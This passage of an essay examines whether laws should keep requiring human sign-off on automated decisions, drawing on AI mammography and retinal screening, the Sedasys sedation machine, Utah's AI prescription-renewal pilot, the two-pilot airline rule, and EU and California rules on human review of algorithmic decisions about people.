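The case for requiring a doctor's signature depends on the doctor improving on what the software would do alone. Breast screening provides some support. ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. Two radiologists found 250 cancers, one radiologist plus AI found 261, AI as the only reader found 246, and two radiologists plus AI found 269. AI alone therefore found 15 fewer cancers than one radiologist plus AI, a drop of about 6%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists in this study didn't see the AI's results when they made their own readings. The AI-only arrangement wasn't full delegation, because doctors still met to discuss suspicious cases before calling anyone back.

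Other experiments are less favourable to combining people with AI. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave professional radiologists an AI's predictions for chest X-rays. The AI alone was more accurate than nearly two-thirds of them, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, because they gave its evidence too little weight compared with their own. The researchers concluded that hospitals would usually do better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have them work together. In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, those without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone.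 Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better.

Doctors can also defer too much. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists mammograms with a suggested rating that was sometimes wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

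I think the way the doctor and the software share the work explains much of the disagreement. In ScreenTrustCAD, the AI and the radiologists read separately, so each could catch what the other missed. In the other experiments, doctors saw the AI's answer before deciding, and either wrongly overruled it or accepted its mistakes. A signature rule allows both arrangements. A hospital under cost pressure will probably prefer that doctors sign the AI's draft because that is faster, though the evidence for it is weaker.

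Doctors may also lose skill once they rely on the software. Nobody has yet measured this kind of loss over months in coding. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In examinations done without the AI, the share in which doctors found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before it was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

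### Eye screening without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients skip. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, to screen for this damage without a specialist. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software refers the patient to an eye doctor or recommends another test in twelve months. The trial behind the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. The software correctly identified about 87% of patients with more than mild disease and about 90% of those without it.

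The maker, Digital Diagnostics, dealt with each of the three rules separately. FDA authorisation covered the screening decision, while the clinic's doctor remained responsible for the rest of the patient's care. The company accepted liability for the software's diagnostic errors and bought malpractice insurance, as the American Medical Association later recommended for makers of autonomous AI. Payment took longer, with a billing code for automated retinal screening coming into use in 2021 and Medicare later setting a national rate of about $45 a test.

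Clinics still rarely used the test. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found 15,097 for this code up to June 2023, or about 6,000 a year in a country with some 38 million diabetics. The database doesn't cover every claim, and use has probably grown since, but two competing products were also on the market by the end of 2022. The economics are poor for a small clinic. One with 300 diabetic patients could earn at most $13,500 a year from the test, and would have to pay for a camera, the software and someone's time out of that.

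Slow adoption after every legal barrier had gone supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion takes much longer than invention. It also suggests why eye doctors didn't resist much. The software mostly reaches people who would otherwise have had no examination, and it sends those with disease to a specialist. In a trial with 164 young diabetics, all of those offered the automated test completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor went. The signature seems easiest to remove where nobody was available to sign. For similar reasons, the World Health Organization has accepted since 2021 that software can replace human readers of chest X-rays in tuberculosis screening, which often takes place where radiologists are scarce.

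### The sedation machine that hospitals didn't buy

Sedasys, a machine made by Johnson & Johnson, gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It monitored their breathing and oxygen, and reduced or stopped the drug if they became too drowsy. In the US, an anaesthesia specialist normally gives propofol, so Sedasys would have replaced a well-paid person who was already in the room. It was ordinary automation rather than modern AI, but the question of who has to be present is the same.

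An FDA advisory panel supported Sedasys, Johnson & Johnson's automated sedation machine, in 2009. The agency rejected it in 2010, then approved it in 2013 only for light to moderate sedation of healthy adults, and required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available. The company stopped selling it in 2016, citing poor sales, during a wider restructuring of its devices business.

One explanation is opposition from anaesthesiologists. Their professional society had fought Sedasys, and its objections probably influenced the restrictions. Another is that many American patients and doctors preferred deeper sedation than the machine could give. A third is the way insurers paid for sedation. *The Washington Post* reported in 2015 that the machine cost about $150 per procedure, compared with up to $2,000 for an anaesthesiologist. But insurers generally paid the anaesthesiologist separately,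 while the clinic had to cover the machine out of its usual fee.

At those prices, a clinic that did 4,000 colonoscopies a year would have spent $600,000 on Sedasys, while insurers would have saved up to $8 million. The clinic had no reason to use Sedasys unless it also let the clinic treat more patients. Patients had little reason to ask for it, since in 2015 Medicare had stopped charging them a share of the anaesthesia bill for screening colonoscopies.

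Payment probably best explains the failure, because hospitals could legally buy the machine for two years and mostly didn't. Opposition mattered earlier, when it delayed approval and limited what the machine could do. The two causes are hard to separate completely, since a requirement to keep an anaesthesia professional nearby also reduced the savings. Neither the licence nor any evidence that the specialist made light sedation safer seems to have decided the outcome.

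### Utah's refills

Utah relaxed the licensing rule itself in October 2025, when it agreed to let Doctronic, a telehealth company, renew prescriptions with an AI system. The service opened to patients around the turn of the year. Patients prove their identity and photograph the pill bottle. The program checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent blood tests, and then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or passes the case to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

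The program can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The original list had 192 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists know which renewals come from the AI and can question them. The contract published by the state, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), reduces human review in three stages. Doctors check every renewal before it goes out for the first 250 patients, then every renewal after it goes out for the next 1,000, and then 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The state has since applied the 250-patient threshold to each class of drug separately.

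The state's licensing division also promised by contract not to enforce its rules against the "named prescriber", a nominally involved clinician whose name appears on renewals but who has no direct contact with the patient.

According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They thought 31% of the referrals were overcautious. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the state has begun an independent one, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

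The doctors were therefore reviewing the renewals, not just approving them. If the same 9% held in the final stage, doctors would want more information about 90 of every 1,000 renewals, but they would see only about 5 to 9 of those in monthly samples, after the patients had their medicine. Not all 90 would be dangerous; the state's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported after about three months that nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and that the cases of disagreement ranged from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk.

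Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarises later data that local journalists obtained. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests made from January to September. That is under 26%, far below 72%, presumably because many requests failed an eligibility check or patients gave up before getting a recommendation. Volunteer clinicians working for the state flagged 13 reviewed renewals as safety concerns, and in all 13 both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI.

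Deseret News (2026) reported in April that the program had to complete 250 renewals in each of nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, before it could leave the first stage. At a pace of fewer than 600 in nine months, that would take almost three years, but the contract runs for one year and the state can extend it by at most one more. Becker's Hospital Review describes each class as moving on separately, in which case the most common drugs would move on much sooner. Doctronic has a good financial reason to leave the first stage quickly. If a doctor earning $200 an hour spends one minute on each renewal, the review costs $3.33 of the $4 fee. Checking only 5% to 10% of renewals would reduce that to an average of 17 to 33 cents per renewal.

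Doctors' strongest objection is that a renewal is sometimes a patient's only contact with a clinician. Alan Smith, who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their condition has often changed. Nonalgorithmic reports that researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* found no public evidence that the program can see lab results or doctors' notes, so it depends on what patients tell it. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar point, that the system can't measure the blood pressure of a patient requesting more blood pressure tablets, although a pharmacist can. These are good arguments for regular appointments but weaker ones for requiring a signature, because a doctor who approves a refill without seeing the patient doesn't measure her blood pressure either.

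It is unclear who would pay for a mistake. The contract preserves patients' right to sue, and Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But according to the *JAMA Internal Medicine* article, the company's terms cap damages, require individual arbitration and deny that any doctor–patient relationship exists. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled the question, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

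### How a waiver spreads

Utah left its licensing law unchanged and used a 2024 statute that lets its AI office agree with a company to suspend particular rules for one product and a limited period. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the agency that regulates the field must also take part. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, not the medical licensing board, whose members include practising doctors.

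The board found out afterwards, and in April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter saying that the law reserves refills for licensed practitioners and asking the state to suspend the pilot (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The state replied the next day and kept the pilot going, though it later dropped two drugs from the list. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene. In July, Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

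In March, Mello warned in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) about scope creep, where regulators accept one use of AI and soon end up with much broader ones. Within months the state approved Legion Health to renew some psychiatric drugs. In October it announced three more pilots, described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will handle refills, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor therapy, and Nolla Health will write first-time prescriptions for acne. Doctronic's contract had ruled out new prescriptions, so in less than a year the state went from letting software renew doctors' prescriptions to letting it write new ones, although only for eight creams and gels with mild side effects.

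The waiver has spread much less outside Utah. Doctronic has talked to officials in several other states, including Texas, Arizona, Missouri and Wyoming, but none appears to have approved its service by November 2026. The exceptions in Utah expire unless the state renews them. They could become permanent if legislators act on the pilots' results, and the AI office's job includes recommending changes to the law.

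The licensing board gained some influence. Nolla met with it before the state approved the acne pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Professional opposition has so far changed the terms of these waivers without preventing them. Anaesthesiologists achieved roughly the same with Sedasys, but the economics are different here because Doctronic and Nolla collect the fee themselves and keep whatever they save on doctors. This gives them a strong financial incentive to use the waivers.

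Nolla's physicians will check prescriptions for its first 100 patients before they are sent, prescriptions for the next 400 patients after they are sent, and at least 10% of prescriptions each month from then on. Every prescription will still carry a clinician's name, but after the 500th patient, up to 90% could reach the pharmacy without a clinician having read them.

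## Why airliners still have two pilots

Utah suspended its prescribing rules and is gathering evidence while patients use the service. Aviation authorities, by contrast, require anyone who wants fewer people in an airliner's cockpit to show beforehand that flights would stay as safe. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet, and in propeller aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. US rules require two on every airliner. This minimum does not change as autopilots improve, and it is more definite than the human oversight that some laws on automation require.

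For most of a flight, pilots already work at the middle level. They enter the route in a flight computer and check each other's entries, and the autopilot makes the small corrections that keep the aircraft on course. They periodically compare fuel and position with the plan, and change the plan when the weather, a fault or air traffic control requires it. The pilot flying handles the controls and the autopilot, while the pilot monitoring works the radio, reads out checklists and watches for mistakes. People now dispute whether the pilot monitoring has to be there.

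### From five to two

Around 1950, a long-haul airliner carried a cockpit crew of five. Besides the two pilots, a flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel and electrics, a navigator worked out the position from the stars, and a radio operator exchanged Morse messages with the ground. Airlines dropped the radio operator during the 1950s, once pilots could talk to the ground over long distances. Doppler radar and then inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's accelerations, replaced the navigator in the 1960s and early 1970s. The Boeing 747 entered service in 1970 with inertial equipment and no navigator.

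The flight engineer's job took longer to disappear. US rules had required one on any airliner weighing more than 80,000 pounds at take-off. For types certified from 1964 on, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload. The Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 passed it with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, objected, and some airlines flew the 737 with a third crew member for years under their labour agreements.

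The dispute escalated after the FAA approved a larger DC-9 for two pilots in 1980 and ALPA threatened a nationwide stoppage. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings. In July 1981 the task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety didn't justify adding a third person. Boeing converted the early 767s it had already built with an engineer's station. Computers now monitored the engines, fuel and hydraulics and alerted the pilots to faults.

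By then, two-pilot jets had carried passengers alongside three-person ones for about fifteen years, so the task force could compare their records. Nobody can make that comparison for one-pilot airliners, because no airline flies large jets that way.

### One pilot in cruise, or one for the whole flight

Manufacturers have proposed two further steps. In extended minimum crew operations, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps. In single-pilot operations, the aircraft has only one pilot from take-off to landing.

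In *Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2022), the manufacturers' international association, ICCAIA, asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to build a global consensus on solo cruise. In the European Union's *An Approach to New Operational Concepts Involving Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, European governments asked ICAO to prepare for both solo cruise and single-pilot flights, provided that safety was at least equal. They described solo cruise as an early step that would ultimately lead to a single pilot. Some airlines are interested too. Ryanair's chief executive, Michael O'Leary, has said he would like one pilot to fly his company's 737s, according to FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now*.

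Letting one pilot fly alone during cruise would save money on long flights. An airline has to roster a third pilot if the duty period, including preparation and delays, exceeds the limit for two, as an analyst explains in Khaleej Times' *Flydubai Tel Aviv flight diversion* (2026). If two pilots could take turns sleeping, the airline might not need the third. Suppose that a pilot costs $300 per flight hour. On a 12-hour flight with 300 passengers, the airline would save $3,600, or $12 per passenger. On a two-hour flight with 150 passengers, dropping a co-pilot who costs $200 an hour would save less than $3 per passenger.

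Solo cruise would save money on long-haul flights only if regulators also let two pilots stay on duty longer, because otherwise airlines would still need the third pilot. A study of solo cruise for European regulators assumed that the duty limits would stay the same, and so expected new costs for equipment and training but no economic benefit.

### What the European study tested

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned that study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, which published its results in June 2025 as *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025). The group first described how two pilots handle events such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a sick passenger, then asked what would change if one of them was asleep. They reviewed the literature, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran two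 simulator experiments. One, in an Airbus A320 simulator, examined fatigue, boredom and sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking. The other, in an A350 simulator, examined normal flight and emergencies. The resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes, including time to wake up fully and hear what had happened.

| Hazard | Two pilots in the cockpit | One pilot alone in cruise |
|---|---|---|
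| Incapacitation | In an older simulation, colleagues noticed subtle cases after 90 seconds on average | No single instrument detects every form, and cabin crew looking in every 15 minutes would often be too late |
| Fatigue | A colleague can notice drowsiness | 80% of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots suspected they had briefly nodded off |
| Sleep inertia | Arises only after a permitted nap of up to 45 minutes | Can last up to 35 minutes after the second pilot wakes |
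| Lost cross-checking | Each pilot checks the other's entries and decisions | The pilot has to check her own work |
| Toilet breaks | The other pilot takes over | Healthy pilots go about every two hours, less than the time alone |

In one simulated medical emergency, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport to divert to, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. Sudden loss of cabin pressure is more worrying. At 35,000 feet, it leaves a person able to act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, so a sleeping pilot might have 15 seconds to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask. Rutten and colleagues could not establish that this is feasible.

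Some results were more favourable to solo cruise. Crews responded to an engine fire equally well with and without a solo segment beforehand, and the experiment found no effect of sleep inertia on performance. But the second pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started, and few crews took part. If one crew in ten would make a given dangerous mistake, there is a 35% chance that none of the crews in a ten-crew test would make it.

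Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody could currently demonstrate equal safety, but they did not find that solo cruise would cause a particular number of accidents. Manufacturers had not given them details of the systems meant to detect an incapacitated pilot or support a lone one, so they could not judge how well those systems would work.

A companion report, *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025), covers flights with a single pilot throughout. If that pilot collapses near the ground, the aircraft has to detect it almost at once and then land itself, so it would need to be able to fly almost autonomously. The pilot would mostly monitor it and make decisions when something unforeseen happened, so the aircraft, like a level 3 car, would still depend on a person who has had little to do.

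### Who has to prove what

In the cost model, how often people check depends on the savings, but an equal-safety test ignores savings. If a crash that kills 300 people costs $3 billion, an airline that saves $3,600 per flight would break even if solo cruise caused 1.2 extra fatal crashes per million flights. Airliners have recently had about one fatal accident in every five million flights, so an airline that considered only these sums, and not the customers it would lose after a crash, could accept a rate seven times as high. The regulator would refuse any increase, and it would also refuse if it couldn't tell whether there would be one.

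Regulators usually can't tell whether an airliner with one pilot would be as safe as one with two. To be 95% confident that the rate of fatal accidents is no worse than one in five million flights, they would have to observe about 15 million flights without a fatal accident. A fleet of 500 long-haul aircraft making 700 flights a year each would need 43 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators, component tests and arguments about design. The European governments' paper adds that there is plenty of data on accidents that pilots caused and little on accidents they prevented, so even the benefit of the second pilot is hard to measure, though the two-pilot rule can stay in force without that measurement.

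In *Bedford Open to New Citation Single-Pilot Path* (AVweb), FAA head Bryan Bedford describes the same test for smaller jets. For years the FAA had exempted some older Cessna Citation business jets from their two-pilot requirement, but in September 2026 it decided to withdraw the exemptions, according to National Law Review's *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (2026). The agency cited poor record-keeping, improper checks, and accident data suggesting that these jets crashed about twice as often with one pilot as comparable models designed for one. Two industry groups dispute the data, and if the exempted jets flew more hours each, the FAA's comparison of accidents per aircraft rather than per hour flown would make them look worse than they are. Operators lost the exemptions while the dispute continued. Bedford has said he is open to restoring them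 with extra training and modified aircraft, if that makes the flights equally safe.

A burden of proof doesn't protect a job permanently, though, because evidence can accumulate. Twin-engine airliners once had to stay within an hour of an airport. As engines proved reliable, US regulators extended the limit to two hours in 1985 and three in 1988, and the European governments cite these rules as a model for gradual change. The DC-9 and the 737 had similarly helped make the case for flying without flight engineers by building up a record with two pilots. Cargo or military aircraft might build a similar record for solo flight.

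For now, EASA wants manufacturers to develop "smart cockpit" technology that monitors pilots' alertness and reduces their workload, and to prove its benefit on two-pilot flights before anyone considers removing a pilot. It had already postponed its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030 (Goytia, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, January 2025). Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects that Airbus's Dragonfly automation project may stay at the research stage for some years.

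Nobody has shown that an airliner can fly as safely with one pilot as with two, so it is unclear whether regulators would still require the second pilot if somebody did.

### Unions, passengers and crashes

Pilots' unions claim much of the credit for the delay. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, recalls talk of an A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 (Francis 2025, *RCO Update*). ALPA helped persuade 190 members of the House of Representatives and 35 senators to sign letters supporting two pilots. At ICAO's Assembly in autumn 2025, supporters of solo cruise submitted no proposal, so ICAO made no decision to allow a smaller crew. Ambrosi says they submitted none because pilots had prepared so well. *Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a joint paper by the international federations of pilots, transport workers and air traffic controllers (IFALPA, ITF and IFATCA), opposes smaller crews and quotes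 the European study's conclusion.

Supporters had another good reason to stay quiet, since the European study had come out only a few months earlier. The flight engineer's history suggests that union opposition isn't enough by itself to keep a crew position. ALPA was willing to stop work to keep a third crew member and still lost once the evidence went against it.

Unions may have more influence over whether evidence exists. ALPA says it obtained language in US spending legislation against using federal money to advance reduced airline crews. If that stops public research, the case for one pilot will stay unproven for lack of study. According to *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst and Ferraiuolo, 2025), EASA also asked the European project's researchers to stop promoting their website, and they avoided public conferences because the subject was so sensitive. But they published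 their results, and manufacturers had a chance to supply theirs.

Passenger opinion seems a weaker reason for keeping two pilots. In a 2017 survey of about 8,000 people by the bank UBS, 54% said they were unlikely to board a plane without a pilot and 17% said they were likely to. The survey asked about planes with no pilot, and people may object less to a single pilot, especially if they get used to the idea. Cargo jets carry no paying passengers and still must have two pilots. Public opinion probably does make regulators careful, because, as the European governments observed, anyone can understand what removing a pilot means, whereas few people follow other changes in safety standards.

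Rare accidents have made the danger of a lone pilot easy to picture. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight locked the captain out and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. In 2024 a Lufthansa first officer fainted while alone in the cockpit, and the aircraft continued on autopilot for about ten minutes. Vangelista writes in *Sicurezza aerea* that such cases led EASA to issue a bulletin in May 2026 advising airlines to keep two authorised people in the cockpit. The advice isn't binding, and the second person can be a specially trained crew member who isn't a pilot.

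People can draw opposite lessons from the same accident. The Lufthansa autopilot worked well in calm flight. On 30 September 2026, a flydubai 737 dropped more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds after an altercation on the flight deck, and off-duty crew travelling on board secured the aircraft. Investigators have not yet established what happened. Faced with such cases, a regulator that has to defend a change in public will find it easier to keep two pilots.

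### Whether two pilots still catch mistakes

A rule requiring two pilots doesn't ensure that they stay good at their jobs, partly because of the loss of practice that Bainbridge described. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she also observed that designers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator the parts they couldn't automate. The operator must also monitor a machine installed because it does the job better than she can. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't watch a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. A 150-minute solo segment is five times as long. She added that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person, may require the most spending on training.

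In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Their hand-flying was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognising failed instruments. Pilots who followed the flight closely while the automation was on kept these skills better. Neither study compares the same pilots before and after automation, but both suggest that having a pilot on board doesn't preserve the ability to take over.

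A second pilot is very useful when the other becomes incapacitated. In US records for 1980 to 1989, cited in the companion report, a pilot became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely each time. In 32 cases on charter and similar flights, 32 people died, all in aircraft with a single pilot. The charter aircraft were smaller and differed in other ways, and accident records leave out many harmless episodes, so the comparison may overstate the second pilot's value. These factors probably don't explain the whole difference, though. Pilots in the European survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague, which seems to include severe tiredness, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, it would occur in about one solo segment in 200.

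The second pilot's record as a reviewer is less encouraging. Researchers working with NASA sat in on 60 airline flights and recorded 899 deviations from correct procedure. Most were harmless, but the crews caught only a minority. In 2009 the two pilots of a Northwest Airlines flight were distracted by their laptops and overshot Minneapolis by about 150 miles. When Air France 447 stalled over the Atlantic that year, two co-pilots were at the controls and neither recognised the stall in time. Two pilots who have worked the same hours and watched the same uneventful screens may well lose concentration together.

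Airlines at least test for this. Examiners regularly give pilots engine failures and other emergencies in a simulator, much like the planted errors that Hsu and colleagues recommend. But pilots know what to expect in these tests. When Casner and colleagues (2013) presented familiar emergencies at unexpected moments, Boeing 747 pilots handled them worse than when they were presented in the routine way.

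Pilots also learn to be captains in the second seat. The pilots' federation and its partners argue that junior pilots learn by working beside experienced ones for whole flights, and that a smaller crew would weaken this training as many older pilots retire. That seems right, and an equal-safety test at approval could easily miss the problem, because the less experienced captains would appear years later.

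EASA's smart cockpit may show how much checking the second pilot does. Cameras that monitor alertness on ordinary two-pilot flights would record how often one pilot is drowsy, how often the other notices, and how often both are drowsy at once. If the cameras detect drowsiness sooner than the other pilot does, manufacturers will have some of the evidence they lacked in 2025.

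## Laws that require a human decision about people

An inspector can check the two-pilot rule by counting the people in the cockpit. Laws on decisions about individuals, such as who gets a loan, a job or a benefit, or who is fired, are much harder to check because they usually require a human to be involved without specifying how much. When a decision is wrong, most of the harm falls on the applicant or employee, so the organisation has little reason of its own to review more carefully than the law demands.

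Suppose a company wants to cut 200 jobs. Software scores every employee and lists the 200 with the lowest scores, and a manager reads and confirms the list in ten minutes, or three seconds per person. Engadget's *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* cites a figure from HR Dive that one in four managers use AI to help decide whom to cut "often or all the time". In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months through an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

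### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since 2018, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can demand that a human intervene, put their own case, and contest the result.

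This left open who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerns SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions.

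The judges held that the score itself is the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't get the score explained. SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it because it had decided nothing, and the bank couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which binds organisations even if nobody invokes it.

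The CJEU judges took the claim about "almost all cases" from the German court's description, according to the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). They left the German court to establish whether the scores had really played a determining role and whether one of the exceptions applied (MediaLaws, *The Schufa ruling*). How often lenders depart from a score is therefore now a legal question, but the CJEU set no threshold. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with poor scores presumably draws strongly on the scores, while one that refuses 70% might not.

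If the company in the example bought its scores from an outside vendor and nearly always followed them, the vendor's score might be the prohibited decision. If it ran its own software, a court would ask whether the ten minutes the manager spends are enough to keep the decision from being "solely" automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture" and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber's staff had played little more than a symbolic part in cutting off several drivers, so those decisions counted as automated. The manager's confirmation would probably fail this test too. The company would also have trouble using the exceptions, because employees can rarely consent freely to something their employer wants, and it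 could hardly argue that it needs software to end an employment contract.

The rule may loosen, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have taken it. That would remove one of the main arguments against fully automated lending. Liberties, a European civil rights group, lists automated welfare decisions among its concerns about the wider package of changes. It cites the Dutch benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), member states agreed their own position on 21 October and still have to negotiate it with the European Parliament.

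### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act classes software for hiring, promotion, dismissal, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

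The Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watch list. At least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For all other uses, including dismissals, the Act sets no minimum review time and no share of cases that a person must examine.

The company could probably make a decent case that it complies. Its supplier could provide clear explanations, a warning about over-reliance and a button that removes a name from the list, and the company could send the manager on a course. A regulator would have to argue that supporting an overseer includes giving her enough time. But the company would have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, and these might well show the ten minutes. It would also have to tell the affected workers and their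 representatives before using the system. Breaking the rules for high-risk systems can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

None of this binds employers yet. The high-risk duties for employment, credit and benefits were due to start on 2 August 2026, but legislators agreed a new timetable in May, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Digital Policy Alert dates its entry into force to 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices). Until then, Article 22 is the main EU-wide rule on whether a person has to take part in the decision.

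### California's ban on firing by software alone

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), employers must not "rely solely on an ADS" to discipline or dismiss someone. An ADS, or automated decision system, is a program that uses statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces human judgment.

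If the employer "primarily relies" on the software's output, it must also direct a person to corroborate the decision. That person can use the data behind the output or other material, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it for the decision. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on software and that a human corroborated the result. The employee can ask for a description of the data about them.

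The weak point is that the reviewer may corroborate the output with the same data that produced it. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives the example of software that flags an employee for chronic absence when he was on legally protected leave. His timecards would confirm the absences, but only his personnel file would show the reason. According to Engadget, Meta employees have complained that AI tools disproportionately selected people who had taken medical leave as layoff candidates. An earlier draft of the bill, described in a California Legislature analysis, required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", but legislators dropped that requirement.

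Even so, the ten-minute confirmation would probably break the law. Nobody can corroborate 200 decisions at three seconds each, and the company would have to send 200 notices falsely claiming that someone had. Reviewing each employee for half an hour would take 100 hours and cost $6,000 at $60 an hour. The penalty is $500 per violation, so the company risks $100,000 if each dismissal counts as one violation. On these figures, real review is cheaper if the chance of that penalty is above 6%.

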